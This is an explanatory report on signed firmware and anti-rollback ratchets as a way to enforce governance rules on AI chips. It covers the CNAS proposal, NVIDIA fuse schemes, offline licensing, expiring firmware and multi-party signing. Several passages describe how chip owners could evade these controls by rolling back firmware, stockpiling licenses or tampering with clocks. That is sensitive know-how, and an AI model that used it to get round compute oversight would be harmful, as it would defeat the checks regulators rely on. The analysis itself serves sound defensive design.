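# Signed firmware updates with anti-rollback protection for governable AI chips

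## What did the 2024 report propose, and why would rules on chips need firmware updates?

Signed firmware with anti-rollback protection is a security feature that lets a chip's maker replace the low-level code on the chip after selling it. The chip rejects code that anybody else has written or altered, as well as the maker's own code once it is too old. Makers of phones, cars and servers use the feature to keep out malicious code and to retire faulty versions. Since early 2024, some AI governance researchers have wanted to use it to enforce rules about AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, on the chips themselves, and to change those rules after the chips have left the factory.

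A rule fixed permanently in a chip can outlast the circumstances that led to it. In October 2023 a US executive order required AI developers to report training runs above a certain amount of computation. A second order revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), but a chip with the first order's threshold built into its circuits would have kept it. Rules can also become outdated while they are still in force. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but the computation used to train leading models has, by Ansari's figures, doubled about every six months. At that pace, a fixed threshold falls behind by a factor of ten in about twenty months. Training techniques change too. One much-discussed rule would slow the connections between chips to prevent anyone from building a cluster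 big enough for the largest training runs, but start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

Rules on chips also need firmware updates because the code that enforces them will contain bugs, and an owner who wants to escape a rule has a reason to look for them. Fixing a bug means installing new code, but anyone who can install code of their own choosing can also remove the rule. For this reason, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) puts the loading of alternative firmware first among the attacks to prevent. Only the right party should be able to change the code.

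### How a chip checks its code, and why a signature is not enough

Firmware is the low-level code that starts and runs a chip's internal parts. Privacy International's *The hidden threat* describes it as software programmed into particular components to help them work. The code is stored in memory on or beside the chip, so an update can replace it.

A digital signature is a short string of data that the maker computes from a file with a secret signing key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the holder of the secret key and has not changed since it was signed. Secure boot applies this check when the chip starts, with each stage of the start-up code checking the signature of the next stage before running it. The first stage must be a small, fixed part of the hardware that nobody can replace, called the root of trust. In Apple's devices it is the Boot ROM,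 according to Apple's *Hardware security overview*.

In remote attestation, the chip collects information about itself, including what firmware it is running, and signs it with its own key so that a regulator or customer elsewhere can rely on the report. An operating license is a signed permission that expires, and the chip stops working without a valid one.

Secure boot alone does not stop an owner from reinstalling old firmware. Suppose that last year a chip maker released version 7 of its firmware, which has no rule about how owners may use the chip. This year it releases version 8, which refuses to run large jobs without a license. An owner could edit version 8 to remove the rule, but the edited file would no longer match its signature and the chip would not start with it. It would be easier to reinstall version 7, which the chip would still accept because the maker signed it. The signature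 shows who produced the file and that it is intact, but not whether the maker still wants anyone to run it.

| Firmware the owner tries to load | Signature check alone | Signature check plus a stored minimum version of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 8, as released | Runs | Runs |
| Version 8, with the rule edited out | Rejected | Rejected |
| Version 7, as released, without the rule | Runs | Rejected |

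Chip makers faced this problem long before anyone thought of putting AI policy on a chip. NVIDIA's documentation page *Ratcheting* explains that obsolete code still has the credentials to pass secure boot, so attackers could reinstall an old version to exploit a flaw that a newer one had fixed. Petrie applies the same reasoning to rules. A chip would accept an old version that lacks a licensing rule just as it would accept one with a security hole, because both are correctly signed. The remedy in both cases is a version ratchet, a stored minimum version number that can only increase. Chips often store it in fuses that nobody can reset.

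The ratchet blocks old firmware only if somebody raises the minimum. If the minimum in the example had stayed at 7, the last row of the table would read "Runs" in both columns. Petrie therefore proposes that the factory raise the minimum before selling new chips, and that existing owners raise it when they first install the new firmware. Regulators would then ask for attestation that the minimum had changed. Even so, every signed release at or above the minimum remains usable. If version 8 has a security flaw and version 9 fixes it, the owner of a chip whose minimum is still 8 can keep running the faulty version.

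### The proposal of January 2024

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published the governance proposal in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) on January 8, 2024. CNAS (2024) announced that day that it had produced the report with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report was written by Onni Aarne, a consultant at that institute, and Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS.

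Aarne, Fist and Withers were dissatisfied with export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers were already getting around the restrictions. The three argued that broad controls are hard to enforce, hurt American firms, and give foreign buyers a reason to remove American parts from their supply chains. If the chips themselves could enforce conditions, officials could target particular users and uses, and when regulations changed, a software update could apply the new rules to chips already in use.

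The design centers on a hardened security module, a dedicated and physically protected component on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where the rules require an operating license, that the license is current. If any check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. The module needs to contain very little policy, because limits on what the owner may do with the chip belong in the firmware it has checked. That firmware can also attest to outsiders what the chip is running. Outdated rules can therefore be replaced by approving new firmware, without altering the module, which is hard to change.

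CNAS put export control first among the uses. A chip acquired in breach of an export agreement could lose its license and with it most of its value. Later, the same chips might help enforce international agreements on training and deploying large models, or let developers prove how much computation a training run had used, as a reporting rule might require. The report's example of such a rule was the 2023 executive order, which lapsed about a year after the report came out. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss the international use more fully in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* and see the most distinctive advantages of such chips there. The workshop report *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives the underlying argument that if each side can rely on the chips to enforce a safety standard, each has more confidence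 that the other is complying and more reason to cooperate.

The authors did not want to wait for perfect hardware, and they laid out a sequence:

- In the short term, firmware updates would bring an early form of operating license to exported chips, as an extra precaution for sales already planned to places with a high risk of diversion.
- Next, chips would become tamper-evident, meaning that an attempt to interfere with them leaves a lasting mark. That could be enough wherever inspectors can visit from time to time.
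- Later generations would move towards tamper-proof hardware, which would make inspections less necessary.

The first stage depends most on anti-rollback protection. The rule at that stage exists only in code, on hardware that was not designed to enforce it. Any chip model already on sale also has signed firmware versions that predate the rule, and an owner unwilling to comply would try to install one of them.

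CNAS also argued that much of the necessary functionality was already in wide use, on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. iPhones block unauthorised applications, Google checks remotely that chips in its data centers are uncompromised, and some multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Not all of these examples resemble a governed AI chip. Google owns the machines it checks and wants the check to succeed, whereas the owner of a smuggled chip wants it to fail and has physical access to the chip. CNAS acknowledged that commercial versions of these features were not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with such access, and treated hardening as the main technical challenge. Two years later, Ansari similarly judged that a licensing scheme built on the signed firmware, secure boot and attestation already in NVIDIA's H100, a data-center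 AI chip, was a near-term prospect, but that a version able to resist determined adversaries still needed research. Updating is part of that research, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unanswered question how to change governance firmware on a chip in operation without opening it to attack.

Aarne, Fist and Withers asked for a White House order setting up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology to get these mechanisms into all export-controlled data-center AI chips. The Commerce Department would reward chip firms for the work with promises about future access to export markets. The authors added that officials need not use the mechanisms at once, because chips that already had them would allow a quick response to later developments. This argument depends entirely on firmware updates, since a government can delay writing a rule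 only if it can still install the rule afterwards. Owners might dislike buying a chip whose rules somebody else will write later.

### What the report says about old firmware, and what others added

The summary that CNAS published on its website calls for firmware that is "valid" and "up-to-date", and says that after a vulnerability is discovered, users would have "no choice but to update" to a version without it. The summary does not use the word "rollback", and it does not describe a stored minimum version or any other way to tell old firmware from new. Petrie, who built on the full report, writes that it gave a broad overview and so did not concentrate on the technical details of a specific licensing design.

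*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a CNAS follow-up that Fist co-wrote, came out in December 2024. It cites the January report on the security module's role in patching weaknesses remotely and keeping compromised software off the chip. It also mentions "firmware verification and rollback protection", but as features that NVIDIA's data-center chips already had, citing NVIDIA's product literature. The demand for up-to-date firmware comes from Aarne, Fist and Withers. Petrie argued explicitly in April 2024 for a version ratchet to stop owners from going back to firmware without the rule.

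Aarne helped to develop the design further that August. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate secure processor between the AI chip and the outside world, with the rules in the processor's firmware. Petrie and colleagues want the rules to be flexible for the same reason that the fate of the 2023 order suggests: it is hard to predict what rules a developing technology will need, and fixed ones pile up after they have stopped being useful. A new version of the firmware would need signatures from a quorum of authorised parties, and the processor would block the chip unless it received an update regularly, for example every three months. Petrie and colleagues deliberately made an exception to anti-rollback. Chips could always return to one permanently approved version with a minimal set of rules, such as a cap on the size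 of clusters, so that nobody could use compulsory updates to impose ever more intrusive rules.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes firmware as the fastest route to a working off-switch, but one vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point. To rely less on firmware, it proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each of which checks for authorisation on its own. The conditions for granting authorisation stay outside the chip, so a regulator can change them without changing the hardware.

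### Three separate tasks

"Valid, up-to-date firmware" sounds like one requirement, but it contains three, and a chip can meet some of them without the rest.

The chip must reject altered firmware. Signatures and secure boot ensure this as long as the signing key stays secret and the root of trust is not compromised.

The chip must also refuse old firmware, which requires a version check in addition to the signature check. Manufacturers treat this as a separate goal. STMicroelectronics' *ST67W611M Security Overview*, written for a small wireless module, lists running only authenticated firmware as the primary goal and anti-rollback as a secondary one.

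Owners must also be made to install new firmware, which no version check can do. A chip can detect that version 6 is below its stored minimum of 7, but it can't detect from that minimum alone that the maker has released version 8. An owner who never installs version 8 can therefore keep running genuine firmware that meets the chip's minimum, without the new rule, for as long as the hardware lasts. CNAS promised that users would have no choice but to update, but this requires a further mechanism, such as a license that runs out or firmware that expires. In its December paper, CNAS expects licensing to force owners to keep updating their chips.

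## How does a chip refuse old firmware, and which chips already do?

A chip checks its firmware against the stored minimum each time it starts. NVIDIA has published the details of its scheme for DRIVE, a line of chips for cars, but much less about the H100, a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of processor that does most AI training). The H100 may work differently, but DRIVE is the better example of how the parts fit together because more is known about it.

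### One start-up, in order

A DRIVE chip can hold two copies of its start-up software, which NVIDIA calls boot chains A and B, so that it has something to fall back on if one copy fails. A start-up runs as follows:

1. The Boot ROM, which is fixed in the chip, reads the first replaceable program from storage. A header at the front of the file gives the program's version level, so the Boot ROM can find it without running the program.
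2. The Boot ROM checks the signature. The version level sits in the signed part of the header, so an owner who edits it to make an old file look new also breaks the signature.
3. The Boot ROM compares the version level with the minimum in the chip's fuses. If the level is too low, start-up stops and the chip enters recovery mode.
4. If the level is high enough, the program runs and makes similar checks on the programs that it loads. A failure at this stage can also send the chip to the other boot chain.
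5. Near the end, a later program called the bootloader compares the levels of the software that has just run with the fuses. If the software is ahead, the bootloader can raise the minimum. It then hands over to the operating system.

The chip raises the minimum version last, after the new firmware has started, so that it can still return to the old version if the new one fails to start.

NVIDIA distinguishes between a loader's check and a self-check. In a loader's check, the program already running examines the next one before starting it, as the Boot ROM does in step 3. In a self-check, a program that has started reads the fuses and stops if its own level is too low. A self-check is weaker because it relies on the code that the chip is supposed to keep out. If a maker first added the self-check in version 6, version 5 doesn't have it. Even in an old version that has the check, a flaw might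 let an attacker take control before it runs. DRIVE chips apply both checks to the first replaceable program. For the firmware of the Falcons, small control processors that NVIDIA also builds into its GPUs, NVIDIA documents only a self-check and lists the loader's check as "to be determined".

### How the fuses hold the minimum

NVIDIA stores the minimum version for its own software as the sum of the values in two groups of one-bit fuses, known as eFuses. It sets the factory group on the production line, and no software can change it afterwards. The value of the field group can go up after the chip has been sold.

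The two groups store numbers differently. The factory writes its value once, so it can use ordinary binary, in which 7 bits cover every number from 0 to 127. The field value has to increase one step at a time, and ordinary binary can't do that when bits never return to zero, because going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) means clearing a bit. The field value is therefore the number of fuses set, so its maximum with 32 fuses is 32.

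For example, a chip with a factory level of 2 and a field level of 1 has a minimum of 3. If the owner installs level-5 firmware and it starts properly, the bootloader raises the field level to 3, which makes the minimum 5.

| Level of the firmware | Minimum of 3 (factory 2 + field 1) | Minimum of 5 (factory 2 + field 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Refused | Refused |
| 3 | Runs | Refused |
| 4 | Runs | Refused |
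| 5 | Runs | Runs |

The left-hand column of results shows all three possible cases. Firmware below the minimum does not run, firmware at the minimum runs, and firmware above it also runs, although NVIDIA then recommends updating the fuses. After the increase, firmware at levels 3 and 4 will never run on this chip again, and even NVIDIA can't reverse that.

### What can delay an increase

The bootloader sets the minimum in the fuses to the lower of the levels in chains A and B, so that raising it never blocks the backup copy. With level 5 in chain A and level 3 in chain B, the minimum in the example would stay at 3 until the owner updated chain B. Before burning a fuse, the bootloader also checks two voltages and the chip's temperature. If any of them is unsuitable, it continues the start-up and tries again next time. It burns no fuses unless the company building the product has set a separate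 opt-in fuse, a condition that only software enforces.

These precautions make sense for a carmaker that wants its updates to work, but an unwilling owner of a governed AI chip could use them to keep old firmware usable, by leaving an old version in the backup copy, holding a voltage outside the permitted range, or never opting in. The chip's maker would probably have to set the opt-in fuse at the factory and prevent an old backup copy from blocking increases to the minimum version indefinitely. DRIVE chips report the result of each attempt to raise the minimum to their own operating system, with entries such as "updated", "failed" and "no_option", but a regulator could hardly rely on reports from a system the owner controls. Petrie's proposal that regulators ask for attestation of the new minimum would deal with this.

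Malicious software that can burn fuses could also raise the minimum firmware version above every existing version, and the chip would then permanently refuse all its firmware. NVIDIA calls this "malicious over-ratcheting". If the chip's security-mode fuse is set, the bootloader prevents this by disabling fuse burning before the operating system takes over.

### How long the fuses last

With 32 field fuses, a maker that raised the minimum version once a quarter would run out after 8 years, and one that raised it monthly would run out after 2 years and 8 months. Each Falcon processor in the DRIVE design has only 16 field fuses, which halves those times. After the last fuse is used, the chip still refuses firmware below its final minimum, but the maker can no longer use the field fuses to block a version released later.

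However, most releases do not need an increment. The version level is separate from the release number, so a release that improves speed or fixes a harmless bug can keep its predecessor's level, and owners can switch between the two. A release needs a higher level only if it must block an older one that has a serious flaw or lacks a new rule. NVIDIA likewise decides whether to raise its factory level based on how critical a flaw is. A maker that put out twelve releases a year, two to fix serious flaws and one to add a new rule, would need three increments a year, so 32 fuses would last more than ten years.

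Makers can save more fuses by barring several faulty versions together, since one increment bars every lower level. For carmakers' own start-up software, NVIDIA uses a signed table that lists the minimum level of each program, and fuses protect only the table itself. A new table can raise many minimums, and a single increment then stops anyone from restoring the old table. Frequent rule changes would still reduce the supply of fuses, as would any scheme that used spare fuses to count licenses.

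### Two precedents: Android and Apple

Android phones make the same kind of comparison, but they need not store the minimum in fuses. Android's Verified Boot documentation describes a number, called a rollback index, in each signed software image. The phone stores its own index and rejects any image with a lower one. Because the stored index is a 64-bit number in rewritable storage, it can't run out in practice, and one sample configuration uses the date of the latest security patch. Rewritable storage needs protection that a fuse does not, so Android requires it to be "tamper-evident", meaning that the phone can detect changes made by the operating system. That definition doesn't cover changes made by an owner who opens the device and works on the memory directly.

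Android, like NVIDIA, is careful about when to raise the minimum. On a phone with two copies of the system, the stored index should rise only after the phone has marked the new copy as working. If users may return to the previous version, the index should be the highest that still lets both copies start, as in NVIDIA's backup rule.

*9.10. Device Integrity*, part of Android's compatibility rules, requires rollback protection, but a phone's owner may be able to switch it off by unlocking the phone. Unlocking requires physical confirmation, erases the user's data and resets the stored rollback indexes to zero. An unlocked phone does not have to check those indexes. This lets phone owners run software of their choice, but the same option on a governed AI chip would let the chip's owner escape every rule in the firmware.

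Apple uses a server to decide which software versions a device can install. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, before installing software, a device sends the server a cryptographic fingerprint of each part of the software, its unique chip number and a random number. The server compares the fingerprints with those of the versions Apple currently permits. If they match, it adds the chip number and signs the result. When the device later starts, it checks that the signature covers both the software it is loading and its own chip number. To retire a version, Apple stops signing it. An owner can't copy an old version from another device because the chip number would be wrong, and the random number helps prevent anyone from reusing an old approval. Macs are restricted to currently signed versions only if the owner keeps the "Full Security" setting.

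Apple's approach has some advantages for governance. It uses up no fuses, and the server could withdraw one faulty version while still allowing older ones, whereas a ratchet blocks every version below a set level. A server could also deny updates to a particular chip, such as a smuggled one. But the server's check happens only at installation, so a device that installed a version while Apple still permitted it can keep running it. A ratchet works every time the chip starts and needs no network connection, whereas Apple's devices need one for every update. The two methods could be combined, with a server controlling which versions owners may install and fuses blocking those that must never run again.

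### What NVIDIA's AI chips have

The most direct evidence for the H100 is a sentence in NVIDIA's (2024) product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the chip on a plug-in card. According to the brief, the card has a separate security chip, the CEC, which provides "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation" and checks the contents of the card's firmware memory before the GPU may start from it. Key revocation means that the card stops accepting signatures made with a particular key. It is less selective than raising the minimum firmware version, because it bars everything signed with that key, but it would be needed if the key leaked. The brief also lists remote attestation, so on paper the card can reject altered or old firmware and report what it is running. The brief does not explain where the card stores its minimum version, how often the minimum can rise or who can raise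 it.

NVIDIA may already have used anti-rollback protection on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use Secure AI with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later that going back to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". NVIDIA gives no reason. The hardware might reject the older firmware, or NVIDIA might merely decline to help anyone who installs it. Some customers need 1.8.0 or later anyway, because NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list 1.8.0 as the minimum for a confidential computing mode on the H100 and H200. That mode protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine.

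The start-up sequence of these chips is better documented. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, covers Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. A security processor inside the GPU starts from fixed memory, verifies the signature on a small program and runs it. That program then verifies and loads the GPU's main control firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) adds that on cards with the external security chip, both that chip and the GPU's Boot ROM check the security processor's firmware.

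The kernel documentation describes signature checks in this sequence but no comparison of versions. This matters because the control firmware usually comes bundled with NVIDIA's driver, the software on the host computer that operates the GPU. Gu and colleagues explain that the driver passes this firmware to the GPU during start-up, so an owner who installs an older driver also supplies older control firmware. The product brief mentions rollback protection only for the firmware memory on the card, so it is unclear whether an H100 would refuse old control firmware from a driver. Anyone planning to put a rule in the control firmware would need to find out first.

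Open-source code shows the fuses in more detail for Ampere, the generation before Hopper. Courbot (2025), in *[PATCH v3 13/19] gpu*, contributed Linux driver code that reads firmware versions from the fuses of five Ampere chips. Each control processor has 16 version registers, so different pieces of firmware can have different minimum versions. The five chips do not include the one in the A100, NVIDIA's main AI training product of that generation.

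A firmware file for these chips can carry several signatures, each for a different version number stored in the chip's fuses. In Courbot's */linux/drivers/gpu/nova-core/firmware/fwsec.rs*, the driver reads the version in the fuses, looks for the matching signature and stops if the file has none. The driver therefore rejects old firmware once the fused version is higher than any for which NVIDIA signed it. An owner could rewrite the driver to skip this step, but would gain little because the hardware itself verifies the signature on the most trusted firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. Courbot's comments indicate that the hardware uses a fuse register for this check.

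### Ampere cards without the security chip

NVIDIA also sold some Ampere cards both with and without the external security chip, so comparing the two versions can show what depends on that chip. In *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, NVIDIA told customers that a severe shortage had led it to offer six cards, including the 80-gigabyte A100, in versions without the chip. The notice is undated but probably comes from around early 2022, since NVIDIA rewrote the root-of-trust section of its brief for the A16, one of the six cards, in March 2022 (NVIDIA, 2023).

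The cards without the chip kept secure boot, secure firmware updates and rollback protection, because the GPU has its own root of trust. They lost firmware attestation, so they could not prove to an outsider which firmware they were running. They also lost key revocation, so they could not be made to reject NVIDIA's signing key if it leaked, and they could no longer receive updates through a separate management channel. Only the part number distinguishes the two versions, so a regulator could not assume that every A100 had the same features.

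### How little outsiders can check

Most of this evidence consists of brief statements by NVIDIA about its own products. Gu and colleagues found that the company documents little of what the H100's security processors do and keeps most of the relevant firmware closed. They had to infer the processors' roles by intercepting communications between the processors and the driver and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They still could not settle which processor handles attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and the patents named different ones.

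NVIDIA's descriptions do not always match on simpler points either. The Ampere notice refers to a root of trust embedded in the GPU, while an NVIDIA blog post presents the on-die root of trust as new in Hopper. The post dates firmware authentication to the Volta generation, and firmware revocation and defences against fault injection to Turing and Ampere. It also lists software rollback among the attacks that the H100's confidential computing protects against. Neither the post nor the product brief reports a test showing that an H100 will not start with retired firmware. Such a test would be stronger evidence than a product brief for CNAS's argument that much of the necessary functionality already exists.

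Some GPUs lack even the signature check. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that Arm's Mali GPUs, found in many mobile devices, load firmware for their control processor from an ordinary system folder without verifying it. The earlier MOLE attack used this gap to install malicious firmware, which could copy protected data at more than 40 megabytes a second and alter the results of AI models. Hasan proposes adding a signature check and a version counter, but has only emulated the design in software. The signature check has to come first, because without it an owner could write any version number into an old file.

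## How would owners be made to install new rules, and who would decide them?

A version ratchet cannot make an owner install the next version. Two main proposals address this. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working once it has used up a signed allowance, so a regulator can refuse the next allowance to an owner who has not updated. With an update lifetime, the firmware itself expires.

### Offline licensing

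CNAS and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described offline licensing in January 2024. Petrie then worked out the simplest version that a firmware update could deliver. A license is a small file with three entries: a number of clock cycles, the identity number of the one chip that may use them, and the license's own number. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, so counting cycles roughly measures hours of use. The regulator signs the file, and the public key for checking the signature is in the manufacturer's signed firmware, where an owner can't replace it.

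After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks that the license carries the chip's own identity number, a license number higher than any it has already used, a sensible allowance (not a negative one, for example) and a valid signature from the regulator.
3. If no license passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
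4. If a license passes, the chip records the license number as used, adds the allowance to a usage meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles. Petrie does not give a clock speed, but at an assumed 1.75 GHz (1.75 billion cycles a second), it would last about 6.6 days.

If the chip recorded used licenses in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory before using a license, restore the copy afterwards and use the same license again. Petrie therefore suggests recording them in spare fuses, which nobody can reset, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of these. At one fuse per license, 100 fuses would cover 661 days of continuous use, or about 1.8 years, if each license lasted about 6.6 days. To make 100 fuses last five years, the regulator would have to issue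 licenses of about 18 days each. With only 10 spare fuses, each license would have to last six months to cover the same five years, and an owner who had just started one could keep using the chip for six months after the regulator stopped issuing them.

Restarts make the shortage worse. In the simple design, a chip loses whatever remains of its current license when it powers off, so a chip that restarted every day would use up 100 fuses in 100 days. Petrie's alternative needs no fuses, but the owner needs an answer from the regulator at every start. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, and the owner passes the request to the regulator, which signs it. An old approval doesn't work because it contains the wrong number.

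A regulator can use licensing to force updates by requiring proof that a chip has the new firmware before issuing more licenses. An owner could delay the update by stockpiling licenses. Ten unused licenses of 6.6 days each would keep a chip running for 66 days, and they would not expire while unused because their limit is set in cycles rather than dates. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes requiring attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before it gets new ones.

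However, licensing can't force the first update. Firmware from before the scheme has no license check, so a chip still running it doesn't need a license. For chips already sold, something outside the chip has to persuade or compel the owner to install the licensing firmware.

### Firmware that expires

Aarne and Petrie put the time limit in the firmware. Each update specifies its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock on the device tracks it. If the owner has not installed a newer version by then, the device locks. The first versions might last only a month, so that developers could fix early bugs quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI began to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

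Suppose version 8 expires on March 31 and version 9, which adds a new rule, comes out on February 1. An owner who dislikes the rule can keep using version 8 for another two months, then has to choose between version 9 and a locked chip. If each update contains a fixed expiry date, owners can delay a new rule only until the old version expires. If each version instead expired three months after installation, the device would also have to stop owners from restarting that period by reinstalling version 8.

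An owner who can stop the clock or set it back can keep firmware from ever expiring. A clock that runs only while the chip has power would measure use, much like Petrie's meter, so an owner could store a chip with old firmware and bring it out after everyone else had updated. To measure calendar time, the device needs a battery or a trustworthy source of the date whenever it starts. Petrie suggests protecting the usage meter by comparing several of the chip's clocks with each other, which might also help here. A mismatch would have to carry a penalty, such as the loss of the rest of the current license.

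The two proposals also differ in whether a regulator can disable a particular chip. Each license covers a single chip, so a regulator can cut off a smuggled one without affecting the rest. An expiry date applies to every chip with that firmware version, and a smuggler who obtains the next update can install it like anyone else. Expiry dates therefore keep the rules current on smuggled chips but don't disable them. A scheme meant to do both would also need licenses.

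### Proving that the minimum has moved

A chip that attests to running version 9 today might return to version 8 tomorrow, so its attestation report must also include the stored minimum version. If today's reports leave this out, Petrie hopes manufacturers could add it as another field. In Petrie's proposal, the manufacturer keeps a list of the chips' public keys for checking these reports.

Attestation could replace forced updates. Owners would prove which version their chips were running, and a regulator or rival state would threaten to retaliate against anyone who had not updated. Aarne and Petrie see problems with this whether or not the chips have anti-rollback protection. If the chips lack it, an owner could install the new version, attest to it and then secretly go back to the old one. If the chips have it, a state could quietly delay its own updates until other states had installed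 theirs. The others could not return to the old rules, so the state that waited would be the only one still able to break the new ones. An owner could also claim that some chips had been lost in transit and so could not report, when they were actually in a secret data center.

If updates are optional, owners will install only the versions that give them more freedom, so the rules can loosen but never tighten. Aarne and Petrie can imagine this working after a serious AI accident, with chips that start out under strict limits and gain permissions as evidence of safety accumulates. But owners could also decline updates that fix security flaws in the original firmware.

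### Who signs, and what happens when they disagree

In Petrie's design, the manufacturer signs the firmware and the regulator signs the licenses. Petrie would keep manufacturers out of licensing decisions because refusing a customer brings bad publicity, which gives them a conflict of interest. The design would still let them distribute approved licenses from their existing servers. However, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could override the regulator by releasing a version with a different key or no license check.

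Within one country, the law can require a manufacturer to obey the regulator. An agreement between rival states needs a stronger safeguard, because none of them would let another rewrite the rules on its chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update. Workers would load the approvers' public keys into each device during assembly. No approver could then use an update against the others, but new rules would be adopted only as fast as the approver least worried about AI agreed to them. Adding approvers gives more protection against abuse but makes agreement slower.

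Voting would be quicker. If 7 of 10 votes were enough to change the rules, a state with fewer than 4 votes could not block a change alone. But the others might then pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly in that state. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto for this reason.

A veto is much more powerful when firmware expires. If the approvers can't agree on the next version, the current one expires and every chip locks. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign anything and disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie propose letting some fraction of the approvers extend the life of the current version while negotiations continue.

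Extensions allow a different kind of cheating. All the approvers could sign version 9, and one of them could then secretly sign an extension of version 8 for use in some of its own data centers. The chips there would have no way to detect that version 9 existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes it easier to shut the system down. With three approvers who must all sign new rules, the choice looks like this:

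| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers needed to extend an old version secretly | Approvers needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Because no row is safe against both, Aarne and Petrie suggest combining the signature requirement with attestation and anti-rollback protection. They also propose keeping each approver's signing key inside a secure device that numbers every signature in sequence and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of that device to further research.

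Another way to lower the stakes is to let expired chips fall back on a restrictive baseline ruleset instead of locking. The 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues contained a similar exception, a permanently approved version with minimal rules. Under the baseline, a small cluster with limited network bandwidth could run any computation. Certain workloads, such as running models that the approvers had confirmed to be safe, could also stay permitted permanently. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It would make a failed negotiation less disastrous, but major states would probably still find that outcome unacceptable because they would not want to give up frontier AI research indefinitely. The fallback would also be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

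Aarne and Petrie also consider welcoming the veto, on the grounds that AI development with global consequences should have the consent of all major parties. Their argument seems more plausible if the veto covers only chips used for research and development, while chips running hospitals or power grids fall back on the baseline.

### The backdoor objection

A chip that stops working without a foreign government's signature looks much like a chip with a backdoor to its owner. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators made a similar accusation when they summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip it sold in China (Fortune, 2025). They cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips, and pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features on exported chips.

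NVIDIA denied that its GPUs have kill switches. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes Paul Triolo, a China technology expert at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, as "skeptical" of the accusation because the announcement contained so little detail.

The denial does not help the case for governable chips, however. A manufacturer could not say the same of a chip with an operating license, which would have a documented means of disabling it. Offline licensing answers part of the objection. In Petrie's design, the regulator has no connection to the chip, so it can't watch what the chip is doing or switch it off in the middle of a license. An owner whose chips have no network connection could apply for licenses by email. But the regulator can still stop the chip by not issuing a new license, and a Chinese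 buyer may see little difference between that and switching it off remotely.

Buyers may also fear functions that nobody has documented. Aarne and Petrie take this seriously and mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They discuss several ways for states that distrust each other to trust the same chip:

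- Designers could start from open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which anyone can inspect.
- Engineers from rival states could design the parts together and justify each choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a weakness.
- Each of two blocs could supply its own security processor. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

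The last option might raise the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10% of the total, by Aarne and Petrie's illustrative figures, and both sides would still need to trust the casing around the processors. A buyer also learns little from an open design unless the factory has followed it. Aarne and Petrie propose that independent inspectors examine a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, and an attacker had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one.

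These measures address hidden control, but not control that a single government exercises openly. A fully transparent chip could still require a license from Washington. For a Chinese buyer, shared signing therefore matters more than open source code. But it would also give China a say over American chips, and the United States has no reason to offer that in an export-control scheme it runs alone.

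### What the law could require

New chips are easy to cover because the manufacturer can install the licensing firmware and raise the minimum version before selling them. For chips already sold, Petrie would prefer a legal duty to update. If that proved impossible, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, could make the update a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Manufacturers might cooperate if the scheme let them sell to customers that export controls would otherwise exclude. These incentives should work on a large cloud company that plans to buy more chips, but they are weak against a smuggler, who has no warranty and does not apply for permission.

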